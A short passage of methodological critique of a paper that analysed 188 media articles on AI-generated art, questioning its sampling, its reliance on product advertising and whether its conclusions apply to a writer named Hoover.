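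Several of the clearest examples come from product descriptions, which are advertising and so predictably optimistic. The paper also gives no count of how many of the 188 articles were favourable, and the researchers acknowledge that their selection was partly subjective. The paper is therefore better evidence of which arguments were common than of how far they dominated. The rise in new creators on Pixiv gives some support to one of those arguments, that AI lets more people make art.

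The paper quotes Wired articles by Kevin Kelly and Will Knight. It cites none by Hoover and doesn't list its full sample, so its conclusion about the media in general can't be applied to her work.
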